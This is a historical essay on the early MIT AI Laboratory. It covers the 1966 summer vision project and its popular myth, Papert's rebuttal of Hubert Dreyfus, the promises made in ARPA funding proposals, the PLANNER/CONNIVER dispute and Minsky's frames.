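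Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (AIM-200, 1969) described a complete chain of programs. Thomas Binford's program turned a picture into a network of lines, another program tidied up the network, SEE grouped the regions into bodies, and Patrick Winston's program recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. Winston's program could also learn what an arch was from examples. Given one arch and then a similar arrangement whose supports touched, which the teacher labelled "not an arch", it added the rule that the supports must not touch.

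This was the closest the group had come to finishing the summer project, and it had taken more than three years. Separate work dealt with curved objects. Krakauer's 1971 thesis (AITR-234), for example, applied a method for analysing smooth surfaces to recognising fruit. In 1972 Yoshiaki Shirai's program in AIM-263 still worked with scenes of a few blocks and wedges. Dunlavey's *Control, Multiple Description, and Purpose in the Visual Perception of Complex Scenes* (1975) moved on to furniture, but only simple furniture made of blocks.

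### Why camera images were so hard

Arnold Griffith studied a simple-looking scene of three dull white cubes against a dark background, lit by one lamp. He measured the brightness at 1,000 points along each of several horizontal lines across the picture. The outer edges of the cubes were clear because the brightness changed suddenly there, but the rest was confusing. Minsky and Papert pointed out a highlight along the front edge of one cube, the reflection of another cube in its top, a crack between two cubes, a spot of dirt and two shadow boundaries. Edges between faces of the same colour often gave only a weak signal, and a coarse scan could easily miss a narrow highlight.

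In a line drawing, someone has already decided which changes in brightness are edges. A program with a camera has to identify the edges, and nearby points may not contain enough information to do so. Minsky and Papert gave the example of a room with a picture on the wall. A system with no information about what a picture frame means will treat the painted objects as part of the room.

They thought most earlier attempts at scene analysis had failed because the programs worked in a fixed series of stages. A typical program removed noise, enhanced features, extracted edges, grouped them into objects and then identified the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. As a rough illustration, if each of five stages is right 90% of the time and no later stage can correct an error, the final answer is right about 59% of the time.

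They proposed a "vertical" system instead, in which a guess about an object could send the program back to look at the image again. Griffith had a working example, a program that first found some of the edges, then used clues such as parallel lines to guess where others should be, and checked each guess against the picture. Checking a particular place for an edge takes much less computation than searching everywhere, and the program had to check only tens of lines instead of thousands.

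This criticism applies to much of the 1966 plan, although Minsky and Papert did not make the connection. The plan ran mostly in one direction, from surfaces to regions, boundaries, curves and names. It had some flexibility, since the program could keep looking for regions until the results were satisfactory, and the final rules could call any earlier function. But Papert had chosen the task partly because it divided into sub-problems that people could work on independently. By 1970 he and Minsky had concluded that the sub-problems depended on one another. Planning to work on them separately was a more serious mistake than the schedule.

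### The popular story

The project is now best known through a story about a professor who expected students to solve computer vision in one summer. In the version that accompanies the xkcd web comic *Tasks*, Minsky assigns "a couple of undergrads" to make a computer identify objects in a scene. LearnOpenCV (2025), a computer vision website, tells a similar story about Papert. In *The summer vision project*, Jayatilaka (2023) also names Papert, but says he planned to solve "most open problems in computer vision" that summer.

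Papert is the better choice because he wrote the plan, though Minsky led the robot project it was part of. The description of the staff is less accurate. Project MAC's personnel lists for July 1966 do show Gerald Sussman as an undergraduate, and he had a large role, coordinating the meetings and sharing in four of the ten parts. But Lamport, Gosper, Greenblatt and Henneman were on the staff, and Guzman and Geffner were research assistants. The other four are not in the lists and may have been the "summer workers" whom Papert wanted to use effectively. Even if all four were undergraduates, most members of the group were not.

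In *50 years of computer vision*, a post to a university mailing list, Matthew Turk (2016) corrected the story after a colleague repeated it. He had been in a class where Minsky explained that the group had not been so naive, and that Sussman was in charge to bring "fresh eyes" and shake things up. Turk also pointed out that the goal in the memo was only "a significant part of a visual system". He thought Larry Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis on the perception of solids was a better candidate for the birth of the field.

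Minsky's explanation reached Turk long after the events, and Minsky had an obvious reason to prefer it. The 1966 progress report is stronger evidence for the same point, because someone who expected a problem to last "for an indefinite period" would not have expected students to finish it by September. Jayatilaka's version is therefore a large exaggeration. The xkcd version is closer to the memo than Turk's correction might suggest, since Papert's final goal was to identify objects, but the comic omits that the system would identify only objects from a limited vocabulary.

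Even so, Papert was very overconfident. He allowed about a month to get from plain bricks and balls to printed packaging, and then on to tools and cups, but the laboratory was still working mainly with blocks several years later. He also expected the finished system to be "a real landmark" in pattern recognition, though no one in the group had yet shown that a program could reliably find the edges of a white cube.

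### The plan and present-day computer vision

By the last year of the memo series, MIT researchers were approaching recognition very differently. Bryan Russell and colleagues introduced LabelMe (AIM-2005-025), a web tool for marking and naming objects in photographs. Programs that learn to recognise objects need many examples, and LabelMe began with 10,000 images, 3,000 of them labelled. In AIM-2005-036, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported that a model of the brain's visual system could match people at categorising complex images seen very briefly.

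By 2023, computers could do everything on Papert's list, though Jayatilaka wrote that year that the 1966 plan was still incomplete. Current image-segmentation models separate objects from their background in ordinary photographs, including cluttered ones. General-purpose AI models that accept images can name a cup, a battery or a cigarette pack, and can often read the writing on the pack. Region description has become the easiest of the three goals, because once a program has outlined an object, it can calculate the object's size, boundary and neighbouring regions with simple arithmetic.

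## What did the laboratory tell its critics and its funders?

In 1968 Papert told the laboratory's best-known critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that his case against artificial intelligence rested on ignorance of programming. Less than three years later, Papert and Minsky told ARPA that their hardest problem was common-sense knowledge, which was close to what had worried Dreyfus.

### Dreyfus's case

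Dreyfus taught at MIT and wrote his first attack, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He asked how far a digital computer could manage the simple intelligent behaviour of children, such as playing games and reading sentences, and set aside whether robots could fall in love.

Dreyfus started from a talk that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, gave in 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Dreyfus found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in every area he examined. A chess program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation after the first mechanical dictionary, with little result.

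Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common source, because programs lacked three human abilities:

- **Fringe consciousness:** keeping many facts in the background without examining each one. Someone betting on a horse might need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just fought with the owner.
- **Essence/accident discrimination:** separating what matters in a situation from what doesn't.
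- **Ambiguity tolerance:** making an idea only as precise as the decision requires. A chess player can judge that a piece is in danger without a complete definition of danger.

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that digital computers could make significant progress in only two. He placed checkers in one of those two areas, but not chess. He accepted that a machine could be intelligent, since the brain was an intelligent machine, but thought it would have to be an entirely different kind of computer.

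### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (AIM-154), an unfinished draft, Papert (1968) replied to Dreyfus at length and with open contempt. He wrote that he did not care what Dreyfus concluded, but did care that people praised bad arguments because they liked the conclusions.

Papert answered the charge of stagnation by pointing out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers, so Dreyfus could hardly have seen later progress. He added that a maturing field works on technical parts instead of whole machines, just as a metallurgist can improve aircraft without building one. This was a good answer to the evidence Dreyfus offered. But Papert also wrote that the field's leaders, Simon especially, were more open to the charge of underestimating their work in public. That is hard to reconcile with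 the prediction that a computer would become world chess champion, whose deadline had just passed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

**Checkers and chess.** Dreyfus wrote that a checkers program could explore every possibility "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert showed this was absurd. Even with only five legal moves in each position, there are about 95 trillion sequences of twenty moves, and a computer that checked one every microsecond would need about three years to choose a move. Jonathan Schaeffer's team did solve checkers in 2007. But Deep Blue won at chess without solving it, so the difference between the two games did not mark the limit of what computers could do.

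Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Richard Greenblatt then wrote one that competed against people in tournaments in 1967, and described it with two colleagues in AIM-174 (1969). Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. The newsletter SIGART printed the game beside his sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about that sentence, because Greenblatt's program did not exist when he wrote it in 1965. But the loss still counted against his theory, which held that digital computers could not make significant progress in chess.

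The laboratory's robot took minutes to pick up a block. Dreyfus argued that a more flexible arm would need even longer calculations, so the prospects for a robot that played ping-pong were poor. Papert replied that the delay came from the vidisector, which the group had chosen because it was easy to program, and that the time had already fallen to a tenth of what it was. The arm could also catch a ball. Papert admitted that he had started the ping-pong story as a joke.

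Papert was right that speed was an engineering problem, but the problem was harder than he implied. He thought miniaturised military technology could produce a player. In matches that Google DeepMind reported in 2024, its table tennis robot beat every beginner it faced and about half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones.

Dreyfus saw language as circular, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but anyone can solve the equations together to find that x is 100 and y is 1. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", meaning that Dreyfus declared a procedure impossible because he couldn't think of one. Present-day language models use the surrounding words to interpret each word, which settles this point in Papert's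 favour. But they learned to do this from examples, not from the kind of explicit rules that Dreyfus was criticising.

**The infinity of facts.** Dreyfus argued that a computer that ignores some facts about a horse race will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people ignore facts too, and accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with a "superhuman human". He also mocked the idea that a computer must search a long list item by item, since even a telephone directory is in alphabetical order. These replies were correct but left out the harder problem. Alphabetical order helps only someone who already knows which name to look up, so it doesn't help a program decide whether goldenrod matters to a race. Bar-Hillel had made much the same objection to McCarthy in 1958.

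**Perception.** Dreyfus argued that a computer could not see a drawing of a transparent cube first one way round and then the other. Papert replied that Guzman's program could easily be made to do so. Dreyfus also argued that people recognise family resemblances between faces that have no trait exactly in common. Papert conceded that no program could yet do this, but saw no reason to rule it out. Computers now recognise faces routinely. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez, who admire Papert, credit this to better mathematical tools and training on large amounts of data.

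Dreyfus accused Simon of implying in a 1962 article that the chess prediction was almost fulfilled, but Papert had the stronger argument. He read the article and found that it described people following written rules to find chess combinations, not a computer program. Four months later, Simon and his colleagues published a frank account of how mediocre chess programs were.

Papert won most of the individual arguments, and later events refuted Dreyfus's claim about digital computers. Dreyfus has a better case if his target is only the attempt to write intelligence down as symbols and rules. By 1998 he had narrowed his target to that, and he blamed the failure on common-sense knowledge in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*. Papert's own theory has a mixed record. He correctly expected an intelligent system to need a great deal of knowledge and therefore to be large and expensive. But he dismissed as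 romantics the people who hoped intelligence would emerge from self-organising machines, and today's neural networks organise much of their knowledge themselves.

### What the proposals promised

ARPA was the laboratory's main funder. MIT's provost, Wiesner (1971), also listed NASA and the National Science Foundation as funders in an announcement of the new laboratory.

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (AIM-185), Minsky and Papert (1970) sought practical systems for robot vision and handling, for understanding English, and for advanced applied mathematics, but gave few dates. They wrote that programs already did well at puzzles and games but "hardly approach the competence of a small child" with things like space, time and people's desires.

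Minsky and Papert illustrated the problem with a children's story in which Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. A program that records her remark as fact will be wrong about the ball, and one that records "Janet thinks it is not a nice ball" will be wrong about Janet, who wants it. To interpret the story correctly, a program needs knowledge of bargaining, which better general deduction will not supply. Minsky and Papert therefore discouraged their students from working on better theorem provers. They were convinced that a powerful intelligence could manage with "less than a million statements" about the world.

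This estimate has not held up. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, collected many more statements than that, largely by hand, without producing a general intelligence. Today's language models train on trillions of words.

The best evidence for the laboratory's approach was SHRDLU, a program by the graduate student Terry Winograd that discussed and moved blocks in a simulated scene. After a user explained that a "steeple" was a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU built one. Minsky and Papert warned ARPA twice not to read too much into this conversation. The exchange used most of the program's vocabulary, and SHRDLU would have done worse if the user had changed the subject.

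The proposals that followed gave more space to applications:

- **AIM-245 (October 1971):** Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, covered the study of human intelligence as well as machines.
- **AIM-251 (1972):** Minsky, in *Mini-Robot Proposal to ARPA*, expected increasingly sophisticated automation to become practical "during the next decade", in both established industries and new ones.
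- **AIM-269 (1972):** Minsky, in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I*, offered a group of connected projects on using knowledge to solve difficult problems. AIM-284 opens in the same words.
- **AIM-274 (January 1973):** Minsky and Papert, in *Proposal to ARPA for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development*, planned a hand-eye system that other researchers could copy.

### The milestones of 1973

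Minsky and Papert made the most specific promises in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (AIM-284, June 1973). They listed a series of milestones and wrote that they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years", that is, until June 1976.

They were "firmly committed" to one of these. A person would tell a robot, in ordinary English, that a diode on a circuit board was probably defective, perhaps the third in the row on the left, and ask it to check and replace the part if necessary. The robot would have no diagram of the board and no special marks to guide it. There is no known record that the laboratory ever gave this demonstration, although it made progress on some of the parts:

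- **Seeing electronic components:** Dunlavey's 1975 vision work still dealt with furniture made of blocks.
- **Handling them:** this went best. In AIM-308 (1974) Hirochika Inoue reported that an arm with a sense of force had assembled an eight-part bearing.
- **Understanding the order:** SHRDLU would have needed a new subject, words such as "probably", and a model of what the speaker believed.
- **Better programming languages:** the laboratory already had a new one, CONNIVER, and kept developing others.
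- **Representing knowledge:** Minsky's frames memo of 1974 proposed an approach, but not a working system.

The other milestones did little better.

| Milestone | Known result by June 1976 |
|---|---|
| See badly lit scenes with the help of their shadows | Partial: David Waltz's program, finished before the proposal, used shadows in line drawings |
| Take advice in English about where to look | None |
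| Learn a new task, such as packing boxes, from instructions in English | None |
| Make a cup of instant coffee | None |
| Watch people, for example to warn someone near the edge of a platform | None |
| Describe a cartoon or stick-figure drawing in words | Partial: Ira Goldstein's program corrected faulty drawing programs, but did not interpret pictures |
| Use SHRDLU as an English "front-end" for other programs | Already done in a limited way by 1973 |
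| Make real use of tenses, possibility and indirect reference | No general system |
| Fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid | Partial: Drew McDermott's TOPLE did some of this, but took formal statements instead of English |
| Extend SHRDLU by describing the changes in English | None beyond defining new words |

General-purpose AI models now do most of the language tasks on this list and can describe a cartoon. In 1973 Minsky and Papert thought the topics they had already considered were "a significant fraction" of what intelligence required. They expected the total number of parts to be large, but smaller than the number of subsystems in an Apollo mission.

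The proposals contained little about economic effects. Minsky and Papert promised "industrial consequences" from the diode demonstration and suggested uses in assembly, maintenance and repair, but did not discuss what would happen to the people who did those jobs. They also did not discuss risks from intelligent machines in AIM-284 or in AIM-185, where they set out their aims and methods. In his reply to Dreyfus, Papert had mentioned the "grave social and psychological problems" that robots like Isaac Asimov's would bring, but he did not pursue the subject.

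### Criticism from inside

Some of the sharpest criticism of the laboratory's work came from its own members. AIM-245 warned about successes whose principles were not understood. The following spring, Sussman and McDermott attacked PLANNER, the programming language that was the basis for much of the optimism in AIM-185.

Carl Hewitt had designed PLANNER so that a programmer could state a goal and leave much of the method to the system. Given "A implies B", PLANNER could add B to its store of facts whenever A was added, or try to establish A whenever B was the goal. When it had several options, it tried one, and if that failed, it automatically went back to the most recent choice and tried the next option. Minsky and Papert planned to rebuild their vision programs around the language.

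In AIM-255A, "Why Conniving Is Better Than Planning" (1972), Sussman and McDermott argued that automatic backtracking encouraged inefficient programs and hid what was happening from the programmer. To take an invented example, a robot must put any one of five blocks on any one of eight shelves. It chooses the first block, then the first shelf, and discovers that the block is glued to the table. Automatic backtracking changes the most recent choice first, so the system tries the same block with the other seven shelves before it tries another block. It also undoes the work of each failed attempt, and may lose the discovery about the glue.

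Sussman knew the problem firsthand because he had helped write Micro-Planner, the simplified version of PLANNER that the laboratory used. The criticism also followed from Minsky and Papert's principle in AIM-185 that a good system should learn something from a false hypothesis instead of just abandoning it. Sussman and McDermott offered CONNIVER as a replacement that gave programmers more control over what to keep and what to try next. By June 1973 students were rewriting parts of SHRDLU in CONNIVER, but AIM-284 also proposed another year of work on PLANNER and reported that groups at Stanford, Carnegie-Mellon and Edinburgh were using similar languages.

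### Frames

AIM-284 describes a different problem, which Eugene Charniak met in his work on children's stories. In one story, Janet wants to buy Jack a top for his birthday. Penny says that Jack has a top, and that "he will make you take it back". Readers know that "it" means the new top. Charniak wrote a rule to explain this: if someone might not like a present, expect it to go back to the shop. When he changed the story slightly, the rule no longer applied, although readers still understood what "it" meant. He could repair the rule, but each new version failed when he changed the story again.

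Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (AIM-306, June 1974) argued that theories of thinking had been built from pieces that were too small and too unstructured. He proposed larger ones, called frames. A frame describes a familiar kind of situation and has slots for its details, many of them already filled with what one would normally expect. His frame for a child's birthday party included these:

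| Slot | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Clothes | Sunday best |
| Present | Bought and wrapped, and must please the host |
| Games | Hide and seek |
| Decorations | Balloons |
| Food | Cake, ice cream |
| Cake | Candles to blow out, a wish, a song |

This frame helps the reader understand Charniak's story. The word "birthday" brings the frame to mind, and the reader puts the top in the slot for the present. The present has to please Jack, and he already has a top, so another one probably won't. An unwanted present may go back to the shop, so "it" means the top Janet is about to buy. The reader also assumes there will be a cake, though nobody has mentioned one, and will drop the assumption if the story contradicts it.

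Minsky's idea of frames grew out of the "scenarios" in AIM-284, which were meant to describe how things usually happen. It also resembles using a vague expectation of the whole to interpret the parts, which Dreyfus had said computers would struggle to do. Papert had answered that good programs already did this. Six years later Minsky was still working out how a program could do it for a birthday party, and he did not explain in the memo how a machine would acquire all the frames it needed or reliably choose the right one.

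### Forecasts in the press

*Life* magazine published a much bolder forecast in November 1970. In Brad Darrach's article on Shakey, a mobile robot in California, Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, and would soon teach itself enough to reach genius level. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

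AIM-185 supports the denial, at least on the dates. A month after the article, Minsky and Papert told ARPA that no program understood time, cause or giving as well as a six-year-old does. They did expect that a machine with enough knowledge could begin to learn by reading and experimenting, but they gave no date for it. The self-teaching machine in *Life* may therefore be an exaggerated version of something Minsky thought. The schedule of 1973 was overconfident, but even that was for a robot that could replace a diode, which is far short of the machine in *Life* that would read Shakespeare.

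### ARPA changes its mood

Minsky recalled that for a time in the early 1970s ARPA funding became harder to obtain and administer, and the agency even tried to influence what the laboratory proposed. He suggested that this was perhaps because the group had not found "another brilliant youngster" to spend time in Washington, where its former students had once helped to run the programme. Neither he nor Papert could cope with the new demands, so they made Patrick Winston director.

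Minsky's explanation leaves out Congress, which in 1969 had told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct link to a military function. The proposals are consistent with such pressure. In 1973 Minsky and Papert conceded that their earlier proposals had not given a clear picture of the projects' "practical consequences" and promised to be more concrete. In *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency*, Winston (1975) asked for money for large databases, intelligent terminals, applications of machine vision, and a computer designed to run LISP, as well as basic studies in artificial intelligence.
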